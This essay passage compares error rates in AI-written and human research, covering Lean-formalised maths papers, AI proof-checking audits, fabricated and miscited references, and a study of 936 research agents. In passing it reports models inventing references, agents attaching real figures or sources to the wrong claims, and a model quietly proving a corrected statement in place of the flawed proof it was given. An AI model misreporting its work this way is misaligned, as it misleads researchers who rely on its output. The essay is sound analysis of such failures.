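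Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a more recent check of the same kind in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a paper he co-wrote in 2023, where the proof of a theorem misdescribes the kernels of certain maps (the kernel records which elements a map sends to the same place). The theorem still seems to hold. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

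A perfect score on five flags is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 48% to 100%. Castillo-Ramirez also says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. More usefully, he observes that a flag in mathematics can be quick to confirm. If a model claims that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can verify this in minutes. The astrophysics flags were much harder to check, because an expert had to weigh several later studies before rejecting one.

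### Rivin's analysis

The largest search for errors in mathematics papers is much less reliable than you would expect from its size. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used GPT-5 and Claude to build a system that writes its own proof of a paper's results, compares it with the published one, and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". Rivin reported errors in about a tenth of papers in the two largest fields, but an earlier abstract of the study has different figures for two other fields.

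| Field | Later version | Earlier abstract |
|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 55 of 403 (13.6%) | – |
| Dynamical systems | 2,347 of 20,666 (11.4%) | – |
| Numerical analysis | 2,271 of 23,761 (9.6%) | 2,271 of 23,761 (9.6%) |
| Category theory | 228 of 3,720 (6.1%) | 0 of 93 (0%) |
| Geometric topology | 16 of 446 (3.6%) | 862 of 13,209 (6.5%) |

The Rivin abstract and the later version both give a total of over 37,000 papers, but the later version's conclusion gives over 65,000, and its table adds up to 48,996. Its discussion still includes a possible explanation for why category theory has no errors, although the table lists 228. These inconsistencies look like leftovers from earlier drafts, and a reader can't tell which geometric topology rate is right.

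The bigger problem is that Rivin reports no independent check of the flags. His evidence that the system works is that it found errors in his own papers and in seven by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. But the verdict on four of the Euler papers was "both wrong", meaning that the model's own mathematics had failed too, and a fifth paper was only incomplete. If the system wrongly flagged one sound paper in twenty, those false flags would account for about half of a 10% error rate. Rivin's figures can't support an estimate of the human error rate, or a ranking of fields, until specialists have examined a random sample of the flags.

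### Google's formalised papers

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released a collection of research papers that its AI had translated into Lean. In it, 1,109 records carry the label "key claim refuted", though this count may not be a sound audit of the human literature. The collection covers about 24,000 papers according to DoNews' *谷歌用AI形式化验证2.4万篇数学论文，1109篇关键结论被证伪*, an automatically generated news item, and almost 28,000 according to Fraga (2026), *DeepMind usa IA para transformar 28 mil artigos científicos em provas matemáticas*. The labelled records would be 4.6% or 4.0% of the papers, close to MathArena's 6%.

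According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the repository has a warning that a mismatch label does not mean the original paper is wrong. The records are also marked to show that an agent has reviewed them and that the paper's authors have not yet been contacted. According to a similar notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the collection's website, Lean has checked the formal proofs, but the match between the formal statements and the papers is experimental and still needs human verification.

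A small mistake in translating a true theorem into Lean can make it false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for "natural numbers" has stated something false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI could refute that statement in one line, and the result would be recorded as "key claim refuted" even though Andrew Wiles's proof of the real theorem would still be correct.

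Assumptions can cause the same trouble. The collection states some large results that papers cite, called megatheorems, without proving them. If the translation of a megatheorem is false, Lean can derive anything from it, including the negation of a true theorem.

DoNews attributes the 1,109 labels mainly to unverified assumptions and to statements that differ from the original because the AI oversimplified them or stated only a special case. Neither Google DeepMind's notice nor the news reports break the labels down by cause, so the number caused by mistranslation is unknown. Even a low rate of mistranslation could account for most of them. If the AI turned 3% of the true main theorems in 28,000 papers into false statements, that would produce about 840 labels without an error in any paper.

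The unlabelled papers aren't necessarily correct either. An AI translating a slightly wrong theorem may add the missing condition and then prove the corrected version. The 4% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the human error rate. Specialists could get a usable estimate by checking a few hundred records, both labelled and unlabelled, against the papers.

Several leading Lean users had feared roughly this. Ten days after OpenAI's October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that they supported large-scale formalisation but were deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They warned that doing it poorly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

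### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean's kernel rules out invalid steps in a formal proof, but this alone doesn't establish that a paper's theorem is true. According to *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announces a public registry of Lean-checked results, the proofs must pass Lean's checks, they must contain no "cheats" such as extra axioms, and the formal statements must mean the same as the informal ones. The software itself also poses a small risk. In August 2026, Lean's creator published an account of a soundness bug in the kernel, a fault that can make it accept a false statement.

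Comparing a formal statement with the original can take a few seconds or many weeks. Buzzard notes that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero in the two lines about Fermat. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib, Lean's carefully checked library. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement needs about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists, presumably because a wrong definition would make the classification false.

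Even a perfect statement leaves the written proof unchecked. Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement and has no interest in whether it resembles the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1, so the factorisation can't be right. ChatGPT used the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only the wrong text and the message that Lean had accepted the proof would think that the text was correct.

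They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines and notes that it concerns the equations with an added force, not the Millennium Prize problem. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five more, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

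Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In the lemma, four extra derivatives leave a series whose terms shrink like 1/|*k*|³. This series converges in two dimensions, so the paper's stronger bound is plausible, but Lean hasn't checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. So no program can be guaranteed to compare every paper with its Lean code, though a specialist can still do so for an individual paper.

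Other researchers have tried to define when a formal proof is faithful to the original. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) requires each formal step to correspond to a particular sentence of the original, in the same order and with the same assumptions. Its main example is Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumed that the sides were unequal, constructed an extra point and reached a contradiction. Lean accepts a short proof by symmetry that contains none of these steps. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for grading written proofs, applies Lean to individual steps because a strong prover can prove the final result directly without detecting a mistake in the written argument.

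A long written proof is hard to match sentence by sentence with its formal version, because the formal version spells out much more. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers, with its Lean version. The written proof has 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements, the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, and people have to judge which ones correspond.

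For a paper with a Lean proof, an error count should record separately whether the main theorem is true and whether the written argument is correct. If specialists have confirmed that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the theorem is true. The written argument can still contain wrong steps, so auditors have to check it as they would in a paper without Lean. If they skipped this check only for AI-written papers, they would undercount the AI's errors.

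### Whether a machine check is enough

Computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more basic objection in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which mainly attacked the idea of proving by machine that software works. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Nobody, they argued, would do this with a formal verification that runs to thousands of tedious lines, so it could never earn the same trust.

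Hales's evidence is a good reply to this. The social process let Kempe's proof stand for over a decade and has left many other wrong proofs in print. Hales held that carefully built proof checkers make fewer errors than mathematicians do. Readers of a formal proof also don't need to study its tedious lines. They have to read the statement and its definitions, and trust the small kernel that checks the proof, which everyone who uses Lean tests.

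That still leaves much work for the social process, since people need to read the 5,600 lines of definitions as much as they would a proof. Tao's registry is an attempt to organise part of this work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were also right that few people would want to read huge formal proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile it on his own machine and needed temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

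Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a related objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. In his view, a mathematician comes to know a theorem by trying and failing to refute it, which also builds the intuition that leads to new work. This is a persuasive reason for people to study AI-written proofs, but it doesn't bear much on error rates, because a theorem that nobody understands can still be true.

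### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts is the largest body of AI-written mathematics, and its known error rate depends on what one counts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and claimed to have solved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared.

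Retraction Watch reported that one of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew over the sign error concerned Weil classes, which are related to the Hodge conjecture. The number of withdrawals was still three on 12 November, according to Xena. Counting the 14 repaired proofs too, or changing the denominator, gives quite different rates.

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Sign errors that forced a withdrawal, per manuscript | 1 of 722 (0.1%) |
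| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 of 722 (0.4%) |
| Problems affected by a withdrawal | 1 to 3 of 372 (0.3% to 0.8%) |
| Manuscripts withdrawn, among those without Lean code | 3 of about 430 (0.7%) |
| Manuscripts withdrawn or repaired by 10 October | up to 17 of 722 (2.4%) |
| Preprints in which one AI checker reported mistakes | 11 of 11 (100%) |

The error rates in every row except the last depend on how closely specialists had read the manuscripts, so the low rates may partly reflect a lack of readers.

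The last row comes from an active search for errors. Liu and collaborators built OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to validate them. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints when run with GPT-6 Astra. Liu's comparison table doesn't grade these mistakes. The result can't be compared directly with MathArena's, which found a counterexample of some kind in 64% of earlier arXiv papers, because OSVerify examines the steps of a proof and can therefore catch far more. The sample of 11 preprints is also small.

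OSVerify's other results show that an AI review that finds no errors can be weak evidence that a paper is correct. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found one, although it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate of flagged errors in the OpenAI manuscripts would be much stronger evidence of their correctness if several different checkers had produced it.

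Lean gives firmer information about some of the manuscripts. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. If each of the 290 results belongs to a different manuscript, about 252 of the 722 manuscripts, or 35%, have a Lean proof of their main theorem.

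This allows one reasonably fair comparison with human papers. MathArena searched for counterexamples to main theorems, and a theorem with a valid Lean proof has none. If specialists confirm the formal statements, the comparable error rate for those 252 manuscripts is zero, compared with 6% for the earlier arXiv papers. Buzzard had no reason to expect the statements to fail this check, but by mid-November nobody had checked them systematically.

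The result can't be extended to the other 470 manuscripts, which may well be worse than average because a false theorem can't get a Lean proof, so every false theorem in the release must be among them. For the whole release to match the 6% rate of the earlier arXiv papers, about 43 of the 470 (9%) would need to have a major error. To match the 1.46% rate of the later papers, 10 or 11 would. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs. Running MathArena's search on the 470 would quickly show whether there are more errors.

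### Success rates on fixed sets of problems

Fixed lists of problems show how often a system fails, which OpenAI's selected release can't.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own current research. Liu reports that experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, had six solutions accepted by a majority of assessors, so a solution could count as correct even if some assessors disagreed.

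Other tests require a proof in Lean, so they don't need assessors. Several use questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős or conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Problems | System | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, 10 lemmas | OpenAI's internal model | about 5 |
| First Proof, 10 lemmas | Aletheia | 6 |
| 353 open Erdős problems, in Lean | DeepMind's agent | 9 (3%) |
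| 68 open Erdős problems, in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures, in Lean | DeepMind's agent | 44 (9%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures, in Lean | Best later model | 147 (30%) |
| About 4,000 problems chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI's internal model | 372 (9%), some only in part |

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes DeepMind's agent, which solved Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. FrontierMath Erdős, a test by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 problems that Bloom picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A score of 3% on this test is therefore more impressive than it looks beside the 30% on 492 OEIS conjectures, which *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* reports for a budget of $50 per attempt. The earlier result on the same conjectures dates from May 2026, so progress was fast.

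These percentages measure how many problems a system solves, not how many of its proofs are wrong. A system that solves 3% of problems and gives no answer to the rest has made no mistakes. Suppose two systems each solve five of ten problems, but the first submits ten proofs while the second submits six and leaves four problems unanswered. Their success rates are the same, but half of the first system's proofs are wrong, compared with one in six of the second's. Readers of published work care mostly about the share of claimed proofs that are wrong.

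In the Lean tests, that share is almost zero by design, because the kernel rejects wrong proofs and the system can try again. The remaining risk is that a system has proved a badly translated problem. Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from a Google project, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says these are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but may contain errors. The OEIS test took its 492 statements unchanged from the DeepMind work, and some of those may be mistranslated too. Mistranslation would raise the scores if it made a hard problem easy, as the zero did with Fermat.

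Written proofs have no such filter, so the error rate depends on how the system checks its work. Liu describes a problem about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, gave a wrong proof. GPT-5.5 found a correct proof in 44 minutes when it worked inside Rethlas, a program that alternates between writing a proof and looking for its flaws. A single error rate for "GPT-5.5" in mathematics would therefore be misleading.

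No matching figure exists for people, because mathematicians don't record how many problems they try. Claimed solutions to famous problems are a poor substitute. Hales quotes a count of more than a thousand false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem published between 1908 and 1912, after a large cash prize attracted amateurs. To compare claimed proofs fairly, researchers would have to give professional mathematicians and AI systems the same unpublished lemmas, the same deadline and the option of giving no answer. Assessors would then have to judge every submitted proof without knowing who wrote it.

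## Errors in references

Error rates are easier to compare for references than for most other parts of a paper. A paper often has dozens of references, and each can be checked separately without rerunning an experiment. Data from before language models also show how often human authors got references wrong.

References can fail in four ways. A source may not exist, may be cited with the wrong author, title, year or link, or may not support the claim it is cited for. A paper may also omit a source it should have cited. A database search can detect invented sources and wrong details, but someone has to read the source to detect an unsupported claim and know the field to notice a missing source.

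### Sources that don't exist

Early chatbots often invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models made up 19.9% to 91.4% of their references.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools from mid-2025 with web search. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a short description and searched the literature in the usual way. Students who didn't know the project gave the description to the three tools. This expert and each tool could list up to 50 papers. The researchers then checked the 641 references that only the tools had listed, using each reference's DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), its link or a search for its title.

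| Tool | References checked | Nonexistent | Real, but with a wrong detail | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 1 (0.5%) | 149 (76%) | 46 (23%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 0 (0%) | 31 (22%) | 108 (78%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 21 (7%) | 228 (75%) | 57 (19%) |
| All three | 641 | 22 (3%) | 408 (64%) | 211 (33%) |

Gemini produced 21 of the 22 invented references, so the 3% average doesn't describe any of the tools well. Hell and colleagues also count wrong details as "hallucinations", which would raise the overall rate from 3% to 67%. Comparing hallucination rates between studies therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

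These tools were about a year old when the study appeared. In July 2026, the researchers repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were fully correct. With a sample this small, the true share of faulty references could still be as high as 9%.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou repeated the experiment in a November 2026 study, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference when given the same prompts. For leading models, this supports the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (28 November 2026), which said that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The blogger Turner (2026), in a post also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the study's chart as showing that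 the best current models invent no references or almost none.

However, Queen and Zou found that some models still invent references. They also classify a finding as "expired" once the effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size. Here that would be 11% of references, so the label alone doesn't mean that the problem has gone.

Research agents can also check their references before they finish a paper. *BizSage* (2026) presents a multi-agent system for business research and reports an audit of 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. BizSage had no invented references among 894, while InternAgent-1.5 had five and EvoScientist had two. The other systems had none because they cited nothing, which is a reason to report the number of references along with the error rate. BizSage's own developers ran the audit, and finding no invented references among 894 is compatible with a true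 rate of up to 0.4%.

### Invented references in published papers

The best estimate of how often people invented references without AI comes from a study in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they searched 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. Their system had a precision of 91%.

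The researchers found about four invented references per 10,000 papers from 2023. Because publication takes months, they expected papers written with chatbots to appear mainly from mid-2024, so the 2023 figure is close to a human baseline. Each paper had an average of about 39 checked references, so the rate is roughly one invented reference in 100,000. To show that an AI system does as well, a test would need to check several hundred thousand of its references and find none invented.

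The true human rate may be higher. Topaz and colleagues started from the database identifier attached to each reference and could verify only 97.1 million of 126 million references. An invented reference may be less likely to have an identifier, in which case their search would miss many of them.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* uses a different method. Its researchers matched 111 million references against scholarly databases, looked up the remaining ones in Google Scholar, and compared the share still unmatched with the share before ChatGPT. They attributed the increase to AI. By August 2025, it had reached these levels:

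| Collection | Estimated share of references that AI invented |
|---|---|
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal papers) | 0.27% |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| SSRN (mostly social science preprints) | 1.91% |

The PubMed Central figure is about 20 times the late-2025 rate derived from Topaz and colleagues' numbers. Missing identifiers could explain part of the gap. The higher estimate may also include some real works whose titles a model garbled so badly that the databases didn't recognise them. This method can't measure how often humans make up references, because it treats all unmatched references from before ChatGPT as background error, including any that people made up.

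Both studies show that the problem has grown quickly. Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The widely reported twelvefold rise is in the number of invented references rather than in the share of papers affected, and went from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains that the team used AI to separate invented references from real ones with formatting differences such as abbreviated titles.

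Machine learning papers have similar errors. GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference and found made-up or altered references in at least 53 (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). GPTZero sells detection tools, and another conference, ICLR, had hired it to check submissions, so it benefits when people worry about fake references. But its staff checked every flagged reference by hand, and anyone can search for the references to confirm the results.

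Neither Topaz's study nor GPTZero's gives an error rate for AI-written papers, because both measure errors across all papers in a database or conference, and nobody knows how many of those are AI-written. In 2025, 0.22% of the biomedical papers had an invented reference. If all of these were among the 77% of papers that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated were AI-assisted, 0.28% of AI-assisted papers would have had one. If they were all among a hypothetical 5% of papers whose authors let a model choose references, 4.4% of those papers would have had one.

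An invented reference also doesn't show that a model did the research. The NeurIPS board pointed out that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. GPTZero's chief executive said that only about half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or had involved a lot of AI. In biomedicine, some invented references may come from paper mills. Topaz and colleagues found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 invented references in total.

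Peer review removes few invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Comparing AI-written preprints with human journal papers is therefore less unfair for invented references than for errors that referees often catch.

People working without AI probably invented references at a far lower rate than any AI tool in 2025. The best current systems may now match them, but the tests so far are too small to show it. The comparison could be different for current human papers, many of which include references from an AI model. At SSRN's rate of 1.91%, we would expect about 17 invented references among BizSage's 894, but it had none.

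### Wrong bibliographic details

The most common mistake Hell and colleagues found was a reference that gave a wrong detail for a real paper. They could compare individual fields for 399 of these references, and the first author was wrong in 306, the title in 181, the journal in 124 and the year in 105.

The counts may overstate how garbled some of these references were. The researchers first looked up the DOI the tool gave and compared the other details with the paper it led to, so if a tool gave the right title and author but another paper's DOI, the title and author would count as wrong too. Partial differences also counted as errors. Unlike with invented papers, a reader could still find many of these by searching for the title.

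The researchers didn't check the experts' own lists in the same way, so the 64% can't be compared with a human rate. People also misspell names and copy wrong page numbers. For models from mid-2025, a human list would probably have had fewer errors, since two of the three tools got a detail wrong in about three-quarters of their references. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no such mistakes in its 40 references, so for current models the evidence favours neither AI nor humans. An agent or a person can easily prevent these errors by copying the details directly from a database.

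### Sources that don't support the claim

A paper can list a source correctly but cite it for a claim that the source doesn't fully support. Researchers who study medical journals call this a quotation error, even when the paper doesn't quote the source word for word. They usually call the error major if the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that didn't mention the disorder. Minor errors include referring to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major quotation error may matter little to the paper as a whole, because the claim may be a passing remark in the introduction.

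*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations had an error and 11.9% had a major one. Writers often cite the first figure as one in four medical citations being wrong.

This estimate is probably too high, because many of the studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. Authors often cite the same reference more than once (1.56 times on average in the studies that counted). If a paper has 100 references and 156 quotations, 25 of them wrong, the error rate per quotation is 16%, not 25%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* made this correction and got 14.5%, compared with 24.1% when it divided by the number of references.

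Baethge and Jergas updated their estimate in 2025. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and corrected the denominator where necessary. It found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% had a major error. Applying the correction to their original 28 studies gave 17.0%, so the drop from their earlier estimate of 25% came from the correction and not from more careful quoting. The review found no improvement since the 1980s.

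At these rates, a paper with 40 references would have about ten quotation errors, five of them major. The true figures could be higher, because the 24 studies that needed no correction had an average error rate of 21.5%. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so people working without chatbots wrote almost all of them.

Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu reported a much higher figure in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a conference presentation at the Peer Review Congress. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to check 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical articles. For each citation, a program selected the five most relevant sentences from the cited article, and the model decided whether they supported the claim. It judged 981 citations (34%) to be wrong.

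The validation shows how little weight the 34% can bear. On citations that people had already labelled, the model was right 69% of the time and found only 113 of the 220 errors, a sensitivity of 51%. Sarol and colleagues don't report its specificity, and the corrected rate depends heavily on it:

| Specificity | Corrected share of wrong citations |
|---|---|
| 70% | 19% |
| 75% | 34% |
| 80% | 45% |

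The labels were also uncertain, since the people who made them agreed only weakly on whether a citation was accurate (kappa 0.31). Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas collected reported a kappa, and these averaged 0.73. Their 17% is therefore the better estimate of the human error rate, at least for medicine.

There is no comparable rate for AI-written papers. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, real citations attached to unsupported claims are more common than invented citations and harder to detect. Ding and colleagues note that no widely used tool for writing literature surveys guarantees references free of fabrication and misattribution. They are most concerned about confident summaries that merge several papers into a claim none of them makes. Checking each source separately might not reveal the error, because each one could support part of the claim.

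The BizSage audit found that about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid references came from unrelated fields. A source from an unrelated field can occasionally support a claim, so this isn't a quotation error rate, but it shows that a bibliography with few invented references can still be unreliable. Agents also attach real numbers to the wrong experiments, and they could similarly attach real sources to the wrong claims.

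However, an agent can open every source it cites and compare it with the sentence, which many human authors evidently don't do. About 5% of quotations in the medical studies cited a paper that was itself only citing the original finding. Automated checks could help if they are reliable. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) proposes a method for putting an upper limit on how many unsupported citations a check misses.

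It is unclear whether AI-written or human papers contain more quotation errors. Specialists could find out for one field by checking a random sample of quotations from each group against their sources, without knowing which papers were AI-written. With 400 independent quotations from each group and error rates near 17%, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven or eight percentage points.

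### Missing sources

Missing sources are the hardest of the four failures to measure, because someone first has to decide what the paper should have cited. Baethge and Jergas note that none of their 46 studies measured them. Hell and colleagues come closest with their comparison of AI tools and experts, in which the experts chose 194 references across eight projects.

| Tool | Experts' references it missed | Relevant references it added | Irrelevant references, of all it listed |
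|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 177 of 194 (91%) | 118 | 84 of 219 (38%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 176 of 194 (91%) | 119 | 20 of 157 (13%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 183 of 194 (94%) | 157 | 157 of 325 (48%) |

The researchers counted a match only if the expert and the tool also put the paper in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". This made little difference, because ignoring the categories would have added at most 14 matches.

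The AI tools missed 91% of the experts' choices, but each tool also found more than a hundred papers that the experts had missed but judged relevant. Most of these omissions probably weren't errors on either side, because a field may have hundreds of relevant papers and two good researchers could choose quite different ones. The tools tended to choose papers that matched the keywords in the project description, while the experts also included foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields.

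Newer models may be no better at choosing the papers an expert would, even if their references are more accurate. In the project that the researchers repeated, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 each found four of the 14 papers the expert had listed.

Omitting a source is clearly an error when the paper depends on that source or presents the source's result as new. Agents did this in their InnovationEval write-ups, and people do it too, but nobody has counted such cases for both groups, so the evidence doesn't show which group does it more often. To count them, specialists would have to list, before seeing the papers, the sources that any competent paper on the question must cite.

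## Studies that put AI and human work through the same test

Most audits have covered either AI-written or human papers, not both. A few recent studies have put both through the same procedure, but that alone doesn't make the error rates comparable. Both sets should contain the same kind of work, and the checkers shouldn't know who wrote which paper. A study should also count confirmed errors rather than rely on impressions of quality, and correct for the errors its checkers missed.

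### 936 agents and the human preprints

The broadest comparison is part of the Society study, whose text-only referees could barely tell flawed drafts from corrected ones. בליזובסקי (2026) reports in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* that the study ran from mid-August to November 2026. People in the 35 laboratories chose the research topics and supplied hardware and money, but they weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents' studies therefore count as AI-written.

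The researchers compared 202 of these studies with matched human preprints that appeared on arXiv in the same months. They removed the authors' names, and two Gemini models rated each full text on a 10-point scale. Maier gives the differences:

| Quality | Agents' average lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (claims no stronger than the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
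| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that AI agents produced more rigorous research than humans. Their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured pipeline for replicating findings. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

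The pooled result therefore depends on how many of the 202 papers came from one laboratory. Suppose that laboratory's papers scored two points above the human ones, and all other agents' papers scored the same as the human ones. The agents' average lead would be one point if the laboratory produced half of the papers, but 0.2 points if it produced a tenth.

The agents also did a different kind of research. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones) with 166 papers on the subject from leading conferences. Of the human papers, 76% proposed a method that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built. An author who claims to beat existing methods has more opportunities to overclaim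 than one who describes a problem, so the agents' high marks for calibration may partly reflect less ambitious research.

A rating for rigour also isn't an error count, and a judge that reads only the text can miss serious errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues in which half the papers had hidden methodological failures, so guessing would be right half the time. Auditors with only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, and those who also had the files from the research process were right 81.5% of the time. The same paper cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions. Language models can also judge quality differently from experts. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), automated evaluators agreed only weakly with 6,749 scientists' ratings of AI-generated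 research ideas.

The Society study's records are better evidence of accuracy than its ratings. The agents recorded the source output file for 1.92 million of the numbers they reported. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. That is far better than the result for the 18 papers in *Beyond fabrication*, where a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked support from the right source, although people, not agents, did the tracing in that study. Few human papers come with such a record, so the same check would be hard to run on them.

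### Mistaking "not significant" for "no effect"

The Society study also counted abstracts that treat a nonsignificant result as showing no effect, an inference error that other researchers have counted in human papers. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to +5. The result isn't significant, but the method could still improve accuracy by 4 points, so an abstract that claims it has no effect makes this error.

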